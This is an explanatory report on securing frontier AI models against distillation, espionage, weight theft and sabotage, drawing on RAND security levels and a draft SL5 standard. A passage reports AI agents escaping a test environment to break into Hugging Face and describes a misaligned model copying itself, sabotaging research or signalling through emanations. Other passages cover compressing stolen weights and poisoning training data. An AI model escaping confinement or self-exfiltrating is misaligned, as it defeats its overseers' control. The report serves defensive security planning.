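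The agencies advised American AI companies to take three steps immediately. The first is to look for suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, such as new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage, or a single subscription used as heavily as a whole firm would use it. The second is to alter their answers to suspected distillers slightly, so that the copied data is less useful. The third is to share information with other AI companies, cloud providers and resellers, because a distiller who spreads requests across several of them may look harmless to each.

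All three measures have limits. The agencies report that the Chinese companies switch automatically to another route when one is blocked, and test the answers for signs of tampering. A developer could also send altered answers to an honest customer it wrongly suspects. Information sharing is limited because Amazon promises customers who use Claude through its cloud service that it will not show their requests to the model's developer. CNAS adds that companies are unsure whether competition and privacy law allows them to exchange warnings, and it wants the government to say that they may.

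Some details of the advisory do not fit together. The agencies date DeepSeek's campaign for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of the models it copied includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek might have used them for later versions, but not for the original R1 of January 2025. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download for free. The main accusation agrees with what the American companies had already reported, and these problems don't undermine it, but they are a reason not to rely on every detail.

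### The Chinese replies

On 9 September, China's foreign ministry urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed Chinese progress to self-reliance, according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026). The commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use. It accused Washington of double standards and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

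The charge of double standards has some merit. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the rule against distilling for competitive purposes is years old, and that the American companies took no action against smaller developers who might have broken it. But the commerce ministry's reply does not address the fraudulent accounts, which can be an improper way to get access to a model even if distillation itself is a neutral technique.

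Moonshot's replies date from July, when its Kimi K3 model came close to the performance of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected this from China until early 2027. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had drawn on Fable to develop K3 and had built an internal platform for distilling American models. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reported that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited its new architecture. The article also reported that Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, criticized K3 on other grounds but conceded that distillation could not explain its performance.

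Another Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, joked that the company must have set a world record, since Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July (华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). But 1 July is roughly when Anthropic's customers regained access to Fable 5. They were already using it before 12 June, when an order from the American government led Anthropic to switch it off, so Moonshot could have collected answers in early June and again in July. Still, a few weeks is very little time to collect data and use it to change a model of 2.8 trillion parameters.

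Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that outside researchers complained in July that nobody had published evidence for the claim about K3. The September advisory repeated that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert thinks Fable probably had no effect on K3 as a teacher, because of the dates. The advisory and Lambert could both be right if Moonshot collected the data but gained little from it.

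### How much distillation helps

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But scale is evidence of the companies' effort and doesn't show how much they gained. CNAS argues that capable firms in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't do it unless it was worthwhile. That is reasonable, but a cheap shortcut can be worthwhile even if it helps only a little. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the only reason China can follow close behind, or even the main one.

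Directly measuring how much distilled data improves a Chinese model would require training the model twice, once with the data and once without. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that the experiment could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The available estimates therefore rely on indirect evidence.

Lambert assumes that each exchange with Claude produced 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, or roughly 150 to 400 billion in total for the February campaigns, nearly all of it for MiniMax and Moonshot. His team used 20 billion tokens of example answers to refine its own model, Olmo 3. He concludes that the copied data could meaningfully improve a model but was probably not crucial, and he considers DeepSeek's share negligible. But on his assumption, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates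 that about 4 billion are enough to distil R1 into another model, so even a small campaign may have some value.

Epoch AI, a research institute, also compared DeepSeek's R1 with smaller "student" models trained on its answers. On MATH, a mathematics test, R1 solved 97.3 per cent of the problems, a student with 32 billion parameters solved 94.3 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion solved 83.9 per cent. On the much harder AIME competition problems, R1 scored 79.8 per cent, the larger student 72.6 per cent and the smaller 28.9 per cent. So a student can acquire a narrow skill cheaply, but it falls further behind R1 on difficult problems, especially if it is small.

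Epoch AI thinks distillation might cut the computing power a developer needs several-fold across a broad range of skills. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu together. If distillation made a rival's computing power go four times as far, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to 2.5-fold. Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation narrows the gap without closing it, though it stresses that its evidence is patchy.

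The benefit of copying may also be shrinking. Much of a new model's ability now comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns from its own successes. The developer has to generate those attempts with its own model and cannot copy them from Claude. Lambert says that imitating a teacher model's answers is now only the start of a long training process, and that the strongest model is often not the best teacher.

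By these estimates, distillation is a real concern for national competition, but it explains only part of China's progress. Restricting chips might do more to slow Chinese companies, and Lambert thinks it would be far more effective than trying to block distillation. Distillation also helps Chinese companies get around limits on their own chips, because Claude generates its answers on American chips and leaves theirs free for other training.

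### Insights and the rival that can use them

Criminals can do little with a stolen insight except sell it, but a Chinese AI company can use it to get more out of its own computing power. Suppose again that such a company has a tenth of its American rival's computing power. Better algorithms have made computing power about three times as effective each year, so stealing a year's worth of insights it lacked would narrow the gap from tenfold to about 3.3-fold, and two years' worth would narrow it to about 1.1-fold. The company could also use the insights in every later model, whereas it has to distil each new American model separately.

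In practice a spy would gain less, because a rival discovers many insights for itself. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little published information. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. A thief therefore gains only the time between an insight's discovery and its independent rediscovery. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this the insight's shelf life and estimate that it ranges from weeks to years. For national competition, a company should first protect the few insights that would take a rival longest to find.

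The RAND team lists 44 ways to steal an insight. Thirty-eight come from the earlier report on weights, and six are new:

- poisoning a model's training data so that it later leaks secrets
- getting information from former employees
- elicitation, or drawing secrets out of someone in an apparently innocent conversation
- watching or listening from outside a building
- hiding cameras or microphones inside it
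- reading a screen over somebody's shoulder

Several of these would be nearly useless for stealing weights.

Twenty experts consulted by RAND rated human-intelligence threats, and other risks that come from the defender's own staff and procedures, as highly feasible for every class of attacker from OC1 to OC5. A hobbyist at a conference dinner can ask a researcher about work as easily as an intelligence officer can. RAND's experts had given attackers below OC4 little chance of getting their own candidate hired, but almost anyone can take advantage of a careless remark, a talkative former employee or an exposed password. Even a leak to an amateur is serious for national competition, because a Chinese developer may then buy what leaked.

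### Five levels of protection for insights

RAND's main answer is compartmentalization, dividing secrets so that each person knows only what the job requires and no one person can give away everything. The table shows how this becomes stricter with each insight security level. Each level also includes the measures for protecting weights at the weight security level with the same number.

| Level | Class of attack it should stop | How the company divides its secrets |
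|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | OC1 | Basic security, with no special division |
| ISL2 | OC2 | Teams informally share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it |
| ISL3 | OC3 | Formal compartments have lists of authorised people, labelled documents and their own confidentiality agreements |
| ISL4 | OC4 | Encryption separates the compartments, and two people must be present for access to the most sensitive insights |
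| ISL5 | OC5 | Nobody works in more than one top compartment, and all the work takes place at approved sites |

ISL2 costs little. At ISL3, researchers begin to notice the restrictions, including a ban on using their own devices. ISL4 adds strict rules on foreign travel and requires researchers to report certain relationships. At ISL5, they may have to live on site. RAND's experts agreed that strong protection would be expensive but disagreed about when it would be worth the cost. Specialists in ordinary computer security tended to doubt the value of expensive physical measures such as soundproofing, while those who had worked in intelligence mostly thought them essential against states.

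Secrecy that slows research also reduces the lead that hawks want to protect. If compartments slowed a company's algorithmic progress by a tenth, after a year it would have gained a factor of 3⁰·⁹, or about 2.7, instead of 3, leaving it about 10 per cent behind where it would have been. A thief who obtained six months of insights would gain a factor of 3⁰·⁵, or about 1.7. On these figures the compartments are worthwhile if they prevent the theft, but not if the secrets leak anyway or the rival was about to discover them.

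### Weights at level 4, insights at level 2

RAND gives the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at ISL2 because the company thinks attackers are more likely to want the weights. This choice generally suits the safety goal, because terrorists could run a stolen model but could rarely use a stolen training method. Leaving researchers free to talk also helps safety researchers, who need to know how a model was made.

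For the competition goal, the same choice leaves a serious gap, because ISL2 should stop opportunists and lone professional hackers, but a standard operation by Chinese intelligence belongs to OC4. Spies who could not reach the weights could recruit a researcher and take the method for building the next model. A hawk would therefore want ISL3 or ISL4 for at least the most valuable insights, even if ISL2 were enough for the rest. The example makes more sense to a hawk who thinks China can soon rediscover the insights but cannot soon train an equally good model.

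The safety side has exceptions too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that methods for refining a finished model, or for improving its results with better prompts and tools, are fairly cheap to use. A small group could apply them to a model that anyone can download. If such a method greatly improved a model's help with biological weapons, a safety advocate would have as much reason as a hawk to keep it secret. A company could protect those few methods at a higher security level without restricting everything else.

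### Distillation and safety

Distillation can spread a model's abilities without its safeguards. The student model's developer decides which requests it refuses, and copying the teacher's answers does not copy the filters on the teacher's servers. The White House raised a related concern in April, but the guardrails Kratsios mentioned were those that keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking" (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). For someone worried about catastrophe, it matters more whether the student will help make a pathogen.

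Distillation is much more dangerous when the resulting model is published. Several of the accused companies let anyone download their models, and since January 2026 the best downloadable models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's overall index. Distillation is not the only reason the gap is so small, but to the extent that it helps, it gradually makes some of the closed models' capabilities public. A terrorist who could never break into Anthropic's systems may be able to download a model that learned some of its skills from Claude.

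Distillation still gives the copier less than the weights would. A distilled model learns only from the answers the original gives, so if the original reliably refuses questions about pathogens, the distilled model cannot learn that material from it. Someone with the weights has everything the model learned and can remove its refusals. The White House also said that distilled models do not match the full performance of the original. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) replies that this is no longer always true, and gives the hacking abilities of the Chinese model GLM 5.1 as an example.

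For safety, theft of the weights is usually worse than distillation, and who can use a dangerous model matters more than where its abilities came from. An equally capable model that a Chinese company trained entirely on its own and published without safeguards would be just as dangerous. Safety advocates should care more about whether Chinese developers test and restrict their models than about whether they copied Claude's outputs without paying. Hawks should be expected to care more about the copying, because even a Chinese model with strong safeguards reduces the American lead.

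### Why defences against copying do not stop spies

Most measures against distillation do little to stop a spy, and most measures against spies do little to stop distillation.

| Measure | Against a distiller | Against a spy inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Checking who opens an account | Raises costs, but resellers provide new accounts | Useless, since the spy has an employee's access |
| Limiting requests per account | Forces the distiller to use more accounts | Useless, since copying the weights takes no requests |
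| Hiding the model's reasoning | Withholds the most useful training data, though tricks can reveal some of it | Does little if the spy can read the company's own records |
| Altering suspicious answers | Spoils the data until the distiller notices | Useless |
| Keeping weights on secured servers | Useless, since the servers must still answer customers | A serious obstacle to stealing weights |
| Vetting staff and dividing up secrets | Useless | Makes recruitment harder and limits what one recruit can take |

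Some measures help against both espionage and distillation. Toner recommends sharing information about threats and helping companies monitor misuse of their models, since this can expose hackers and fraudsters as well as distillers. Toner also warns that concentrating on distillation could take money and staff away from protection against break-ins and insiders. The Mercor breach shows how a rival could steal good training data from a supplier, which checks on Claude accounts would not detect.

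The defences also burden different people. Account checks and usage limits annoy customers and may drive some to competitors, while compartments and vetting mainly burden the company's own researchers. Hiding a model's reasoning affects outside researchers who study how models reason. According to Lambert, important early research on reasoning relied on Gemini's visible reasoning, which Google later hid. A safety advocate might give up some of that protection so that independent researchers can examine the model, perhaps by having the company show the reasoning only to people whose identity it has checked.

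A company could stop almost all distillation of its best model by not selling access to it, or by selling it only to a few trusted customers. The company would lose revenue, and other people would lose a useful product. The model would also become a more attractive target for spies, because a rival would have few ways left to learn from it besides recruiting an employee or breaking in.

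## Defending against the most capable state operations

A company at SL3 can expect to repel a criminal gang, but an intelligence service that assigns a hundred people to the attack for a year will probably get in. RAND designed SL4 to stop these standard state operations, and SL5 to stop most OC5 operations, which are the few that the strongest states care about most.

At SL3 a company assumes that an attacker may be an employee or may know of a software flaw that nobody else has found. At SL4 it assumes the attacker knows many such flaws, so it no longer relies on ordinary software or general-purpose machines to protect the weights. At SL5 it also puts secrecy ahead of keeping the system running. Engineers can't connect an outside device to repair the isolated network, and if they lose an encryption key, they can't recover the data. The table compares some of the measures RAND lists.

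| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | A few centrally managed places | Physically separate machines with a few controlled connections | A network with no outside connection, or sealed hardware modules |
| Limit on outgoing data | For some research access, for example 1% of the weights' size a year | For all network connections, for example 5% of the weights' size a year | At most 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network, by any means |
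| Weights in use | Software that makes copying hard | Chips that shield the weights while computing | Modules that can run or adjust a model but cannot release its weights |
| Suppliers | Reputable firms, and a list of all installed software | Audited hardware, and only approved programs | Software made in-house or by an extremely reliable source |
| Site | Locked or guarded, with frequent sweeps for intruders | No phones or laptops nearby | Armed guards, and frequent inspections of every device |
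| Staff with access | Screening every six months | Checks like those for American nuclear weapons staff | Nobody works alone |
| Security team | At least two dozen people, or 5% of all staff if that is more | About 100 people | A dedicated group that hunts for unknown flaws |

The SL4 limit on outgoing data covers everything that leaves over a network, whereas the SL3 limit, which looks stricter, covers only researchers who run their own code on the weights.

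SL4 already changes how a company works. Changes to the code that protects the weights take effect only after about a day, so that an intruder can't propose and approve one overnight. The security team can veto products and working arrangements, and the company vets its investors in case one of them presses it to relax its security.

### A network with no way out

The most detailed plan for SL5 comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. Its participants include decision-makers at AI companies, data-centre operators and chip makers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's first draft of a standard, and it covers only the measures that a company has to plan years ahead.

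The company would do all work on its most sensitive models on a network with no internet connection. Inside that network it would set up "weight enclaves", smaller closed areas that hold the weights and the machines that use them. Each enclave has to be in a single facility. Only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed can run there, so researchers can't run commands interactively. Experiments designed by an AI model run on confined machines outside the enclave. Where the wider network links two sites, the data passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one device doesn't expose the data.

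A company could not offer the public a model protected this way, because outsiders cannot access anything on the network. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company that is close to automating AI research and gains more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. RAND hoped that sealed modules would let a company serve customers at SL5, but in 2024 it knew of nobody who had built such a module.

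Training a model across several data centres would also become very difficult. The machines normally exchange large amounts of data during training, but the draft forbids network links between enclaves, and outgoing data above the limit has to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some kinds of training might work if couriers carried the updates between sites once a day, but they list this as an open question.

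Isolating networks would also make it harder for an AI agent to escape. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 first had to reach the internet from their test environment. The draft treats a misaligned model as a kind of insider that might sabotage research or copy itself elsewhere, and predicts that the defences against states will cover much of that danger. Safety advocates therefore have a reason to want isolated networks even if they think China is unlikely to misuse a stolen model.

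### How slowly data should leave

A limit on outgoing data works because a model's weights are far larger than most of what a company needs to send out. The company can enforce the limit with hardware, such as a deliberately slow cable, so that even hackers who control every computer inside can't exceed it.

Suppose the weights take up 2,000 gigabytes and no more than 10 gigabytes can leave each day. A thief would need 200 days to remove them, or 20 days if the thief could first compress them tenfold.

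A thief could realistically compress a model's weights tenfold. Developers compress models to make them cheaper to run, but rarely more than fourfold, because the compressed model has to work immediately. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) points out that a thief can accept a damaged model and repair it later. The paper's method splits the weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest match from a short list of patterns, then encodes the remaining error in the same way, up to four times. After the theft, the thief rebuilds the model and trains it a little more.

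Brown and colleagues tried this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, and reduced each weight from 16 bits to 1.15. They call this sixteenfold compression, though the ratio is closer to fourteen. After repair, the model's accuracy on a general knowledge test was only 1.6 per cent lower. The repair used a billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the model's original training data. Larger models seem easier to compress, and Brown and colleagues suggest that one with 70 billion parameters might shrink 160-fold. This estimate is much less certain because it is based on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, not on a test of the repaired model.

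A slower theft also gives the company more time to notice. If the company has the same chance *p* of detecting the thief each day, a theft that takes *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)ᵀ. The table uses an invented detection chance of 1 per cent a day and compares the limit of 10 gigabytes a day with RAND's example for SL4, which comes to 100 gigabytes a year for this model.

| Compression | Time at 10 GB a day | Chance of success | Time at 100 GB a year | Chance of success |
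|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 days | 13% | 20 years | Practically nil |
| 10-fold | 20 days | 82% | 2 years | Under 0.1% |
| 16-fold | 12.5 days | 88% | 15 months | 1% |
| 100-fold | 2 days | 98% | 73 days | 48% |

A company that bases its limit on the size of the file on its own disks will therefore set it much too high. In 2024 RAND advised companies to assume that the weights were effectively at least ten times smaller than the stored file. Since the compression paper, tenfold seems to be the least a company should assume, and a cautious company would plan for a hundredfold.

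The company then has to decide how long a theft should take. A hawk might want it to last until the model is out of date, say nine months. With hundredfold compression, that requires a limit of 2,000 gigabytes ÷ (100 × 270 days), or about 74 megabytes a day. A safety advocate can't rely on the model becoming harmless, and might instead want a 99 per cent chance of catching the thief in time. At a detection rate of 1 per cent a day, that takes 459 days and requires a limit of about 44 megabytes a day. On these assumptions the two goals lead to similar limits, both far below 10 gigabytes a day.

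Such limits are impractical for a popular product. Someone who reads ten pages of a model's answers a day receives roughly 30 kilobytes of text. A limit of 10 gigabytes would allow about 330,000 such users, and a limit of 44 megabytes would allow fewer than 1,500. A service with 100 million such users sends out 3 terabytes a day, which is more than the size of the weights. Brown and colleagues assume that the company inspects this traffic and that the thief has to hide the weights inside answers to fake accounts, so the thief could not use all of it. Even so, a limit high enough to allow that many answers would do little to slow a theft.

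This may explain some of the "heated debate" that RAND reports among its experts. Some thought such limits were extremely useful and hardly burdened legitimate use, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to such use. The first group may well be right about a model that a company uses only for its own research, and the second about a model it sells to the public.

Thiergart and colleagues let each company choose its own figure. They suggest saving capacity by deleting a model's written reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or by sending out only experiment plans for weaker models outside to carry out.

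Limiting outgoing data does little to protect algorithmic insights. Even a limit of 44 megabytes a day lets out more than 14,000 pages of text, and a stolen insight may fit on one. A hawk who worries mainly about insights should therefore spend less on such limits than someone who fears the theft of a dangerous model.

Brown and colleagues also recommend a forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that identifies a stolen copy. It is cheap and fairly hard to remove, but it helps only if the victim gets to see the copy, so it would be more useful against a leaker than against a state that keeps the model secret.

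### Chips, suppliers, buildings and staff

A company can encrypt stored weights, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights in a protected part of the chip that runs only approved code. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this would be a major improvement, although in mid-2024 it wasn't ready for everyday use on AI chips. In *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere ranked confidential computing the fourth most important area to work on.

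The hardware still falls short of what SL5 needs. Thiergart and colleagues want the AI chip itself to control its memory, so that hackers who have taken over the rest of the machine can't read the weights. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on the main processor for this, and their protection doesn't cover physical attacks on the chip. A thief might also combine individually harmless operations into a sequence that leaks the weights. Chip makers have to design such protections in from the beginning, so a company that wants them in 2029 has to ask well before then.

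Attackers can also get in through suppliers. The draft standard asks companies to buy from more than one supplier where they can, inspect parts for tampering and apply the same rules to their suppliers' suppliers. It also treats training data as a supply that an enemy may have poisoned, so new data has to wait in a separate area until software has screened it and people have reviewed whatever the software flags. According to the draft, even the best available screening cannot reliably stop a skilled attacker.

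For buildings, the draft adapts the US government's rules for rooms that hold its most secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, generally without windows. Wireless devices are banned, and people enter through two sets of interlocking doors. Metal shielding blocks the faint radio signals that computers give off, which spies can use to reconstruct secrets. The draft adds that an advanced AI model might learn to send messages by varying these signals.

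Each staff member would have one of five access levels. Only people at the highest level could enter the protected areas without an escort, and even they could not go in alone. They would fill in a private version of the government's security clearance form, go through interviews, and be checked again every 13 months. But a private company can't search intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against the strongest states and think the government may have to help. They also leave open whether a company's own certificate that its building is secure would mean much.

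### Sabotage

A rival state can also hold America back through sabotage. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes a year-long investigation by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which interviewed more than 100 specialists and toured a large AI data centre with former special forces operators. One operator thought that an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component. The head of security said repairs would take at least six months. The site had cost about $2 billion, roughly 100,000 times as much as the attack.

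The published version leaves out the method and the component, so outsiders can't check the estimate, and nobody carried out the attack. But TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports that officials and operators told the investigators about a real attack on a similar site, which would have shut the site down for months if it had succeeded. One operator thought that simple, cheap additions could block the cheapest versions of the attack. If so, companies should make these additions whatever they decide about SL5.

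Dependence on Chinese-made parts would take longer and cost more to fix. Harris and Harris write that most transformer substations, which supply data centres with power, contain Chinese components that could be used as back doors for sabotage. China could also quietly delay deliveries of generators and transformers, and American companies might blame the delay on high demand. A single Taiwanese company makes about 70 per cent of the small chips that monitor servers even while the servers are off, and Harris and Harris expect Chinese intelligence to target the company. They want America to make the critical parts itself, which would take years.

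Open war also puts data centres at risk. A former Pentagon official quoted in AlterNet's *Ex-Pentagon official warns of national security risks from industry Trump won't regulate* points to Iran's bombing of data centres in the Middle East. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that companies will build many new data centres outside the West, where they will be especially vulnerable. In a survey cited in the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), 61 per cent of professionals named physical security as a leading threat to American data centres, up from 40 per cent in 2024.

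Hawks have reason to fear sabotage, either alone or after a theft. Security professionals told Harris and Harris that China might wait until an American company was close to superintelligence, steal what it needed, and then disrupt the company's work so that Chinese companies could finish first.

Safety advocates have less reason to fear an attack that only shuts down a data centre, since that doesn't release a dangerous model. Those who rely on the threat of sabotage to deter a race for dominance may even want some data centres to stay vulnerable. Secret tampering is a greater danger to safety, because an attacker could poison training data to give a model a hidden fault that safety tests don't find, or alter the tests to make a dangerous model look safe. A company whose goal is safety should therefore first protect its models, tests and monitoring from tampering, while someone more concerned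 with national competition would give the power supply higher priority.

### The case for starting now

The best reason to start on SL5 now is how long it will take. An AI security expert told Harris and Harris in 2025 that even SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years and a "massive investment", and that SL5 would almost certainly require new data centres. Companies are building data centres quickly, and a building or chip designed without the necessary protection may be impossible to fix later.

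The second reason is the value of a model that can automate AI research. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and that in January 2026 Dario Amodei thought AI might be only one or two years from building its successor by itself. Hawks fear that China could use such a model to overtake America, while safety advocates fear that its theft would use up the lead needed to proceed cautiously.

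The plan's timing is also a weakness. In May 2025 Thiergart wanted American companies to be able to deploy SL5 within three years, and the Task Force now aims for 2028 or 2029. If their own forecasts are right, the companies may have an automated researcher a year or more before they can protect it from OC5 operations. Anyone who takes those forecasts seriously should want either to start work on SL5 immediately or to delay the model.

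States may also be stealing models already. In an investigation that ended in early 2024, employees of AI companies told Harris and Harris that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. This is weak evidence because the sources are anonymous and the published account doesn't identify any stolen model, but the claim is consistent with how states would behave.

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme, lasting two to three years, that would cover software, hardware, staff and buildings, along with shared services such as warnings from intelligence agencies. Nevo argues that companies won't do enough alone because each bears only part of the harm if its model is stolen or sabotaged, and a company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't.

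Under the proposal, the government would first study whether a data centre at SL5 is feasible and then build small pilot sites. These would run finished models but not train new ones, and could securely house a model in an emergency if it turned out to be dangerous after training. Full-sized centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and operate them with private partners. Every three months, the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would attack important AI systems to test them.

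Nevo and the Task Force both want companies to have the option of adopting SL5 without having to adopt it yet. The Task Force hopes a company could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Companies would order the chips and prepare the sites early, but researchers wouldn't work under the restrictions until a model needed them. Nevo argues that having the option doesn't in itself slow AI progress.

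This division of work seems sensible, but it has a serious drawback: spies may already be inside the company. A company that waits until its model is valuable may move compromised staff and software into the new building with the model, or lose the model during the six months of preparation. To reduce these risks, it would have to start searching for intruders and vetting staff long before the switch.

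### The case against

SL5 could hinder AI safety research. Interpretability researchers study how the numbers inside a model produce its behaviour, and many of their experiments need direct access to the weights. RAND concedes that popular software for this work breaks even its SL3 rules, because it gives the user full access. The draft standard goes further and bans interactive coding in the enclaves. If each change took a day to approve, ten small changes that a researcher can now try in an afternoon would take two working weeks.

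Companies could reduce this burden by letting researchers work freely on less dangerous models and by testing and approving the most common tools in advance. RAND suggests letting researchers run any code on a machine in a sealed room, since a person can take very little information out of the room in their memory. But some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the most capable models, which are the ones the enclaves would hold. Safety advocates should therefore insist on a good way to study those models before supporting SL5.

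The second objection is that companies would depend on the government. They may need its help to vet staff, test defences against real intelligence methods and obtain trusted parts. Harris and Harris quote a former military security specialist who wouldn't consider an AI chip safe from states unless the NSA or CIA had helped to design it. A government that provides this help will probably want a say in who works at the company and what the model is for. Harris and Harris favour government involvement, but warn that no single person or small group should be able to control superintelligence unchecked.

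The most basic objection is that SL5 might not work. Harris and Harris interviewed a former Mossad operative who said even people who understand cybersecurity underestimate how hard SL5 would be to achieve. Another former operative said today's data centres are "not even close to being close".

Some of RAND's experts thought SL3 was sufficient, and others thought SL5 was hopeless. The experts were most divided about SL4 and SL5 measures that would seriously harm productivity, collaboration or a company's culture. Some insisted that the weights could never be secure unless at most a few dozen people had access, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. The experts agreed more about which measures belonged on each list than about which mattered most, so a company that can adopt only half of them has less guidance on which to choose.

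Nobody can yet test whether the pessimists are right, because no complete SL5 system exists to attack. Spies have stolen secrets from well-guarded governments, which supports the pessimists' doubts about perfect security. But RAND claims only that SL5 could plausibly stop most OC5 operations, and that could be true even if some succeed.

A limited version of this defense may already be feasible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes sites that run finished models behind one-way data links, and concludes that builders could make them now with proven technology. Because the software would be fixed and few people could enter, the report recommends these sites mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Such a site could protect a dangerous model that a few officials need to use, but it could not protect the research that produces the next model.

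### Does partial hardening pay?

A company that never reaches SL5 might still make theft more expensive, but a state can choose among many routes. If it tries four, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of success, it has a 94 per cent chance of getting the weights. Closing one route completely lowers that chance only to 88 per cent. To get it below 20 per cent, the company has to reduce all four routes to about 5 per cent each. Sealed chips are therefore a poor investment if an unvetted contractor can still copy the weights elsewhere.

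However, a state rarely tries everything. Each attempt takes up skilled people and might expose methods the state wants to use on other targets. A company that reaches SL4 forces the state to use one of its scarce OC5 operations. China might decide that an AI company is worth one of these operations, especially once AI can do its own research. It might well prefer another target if the company has an ordinary model that will be out of date in nine months.

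Some measures hinder state attackers more than others. States already have ways into common software, so another standard security product may barely slow them. A limit on outgoing data forces them to stay hidden for months. Unusual hardware around the weights forces them to develop a method that may be useless elsewhere, and an access list of 20 names leaves them few people to recruit. A company can adopt all three measures without building a new data centre, although the data limit works well only for models it doesn't sell widely.

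Hardening can also help a government deter attacks. Harris and Harris accept that perfect security is impossible and want data centres to be strong enough that an attacker can't disable one without being identified, which would make retaliation a credible threat. In *AI Security Priorities*, the experts ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage as the most important area. Deterrence should work better against sabotage than against theft, because a company will almost certainly notice when a data centre stops working but may never discover that its weights were copied.

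Partial hardening helps safety more than it helps national competition. SL4 measures that China can still defeat should keep out gangs, leakers and weaker states, which make up much of what safety advocates fear. Harris and Harris write that states train or support some criminal groups, which then use methods more advanced than SL3 is designed for. China hawks benefit from the same SL4 measures mainly if they deter China from trying to steal a model or delay the theft until the model is out of date.

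## Which attackers company policies and government rules name

A policy that commits to stopping criminals but excludes spies puts criminals first, even if it doesn't call this a ranking. Most company policies rank attackers by the safety goal, requiring more protection once a model can help someone make a biological weapon or can automate AI research. American government policy focuses more on China but requires little of the companies.

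### Whom Anthropic promised to stop in 2025

Anthropic has published the most detailed list of attackers. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) tied sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), to what a model could do. ASL-2 security was meant to stop opportunists. The company had to move to ASL-3 security once it could no longer rule out that a model could either fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or significantly help a person with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

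ASL-3 security covered hacktivists, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, employees, and state hackers who attack many targets at once with known methods. It did not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or the roughly ten non-state groups with a state's resources and the skill to build new attacks from unknown software flaws. Anthropic left these attackers out on the grounds that further testing should confirm that the model would not make them much more dangerous.

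Leaving out large states is reasonable if the danger is an amateur with a pathogen, since those states already have weapons experts. Hawks would disagree, because China would gain from stealing an American model even if it had nothing to do with weapons. Under the 2025 policy, protection against states would come with ASL-4. Anthropic required at least that level of security for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, and expected to require it for one that could substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme. The policy did not commit Anthropic to protecting weaker models from Chinese intelligence.

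Anthropic treated distillation the same way. In October 2024 it dropped a commitment to resist distillation at ASL-2, saying that models at that level could not yet do serious harm. Sixteen months later it publicly accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. The two positions are consistent, because a rival that copies such a model can do commercial and strategic damage without making a catastrophe more likely.

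### The dispute over insiders

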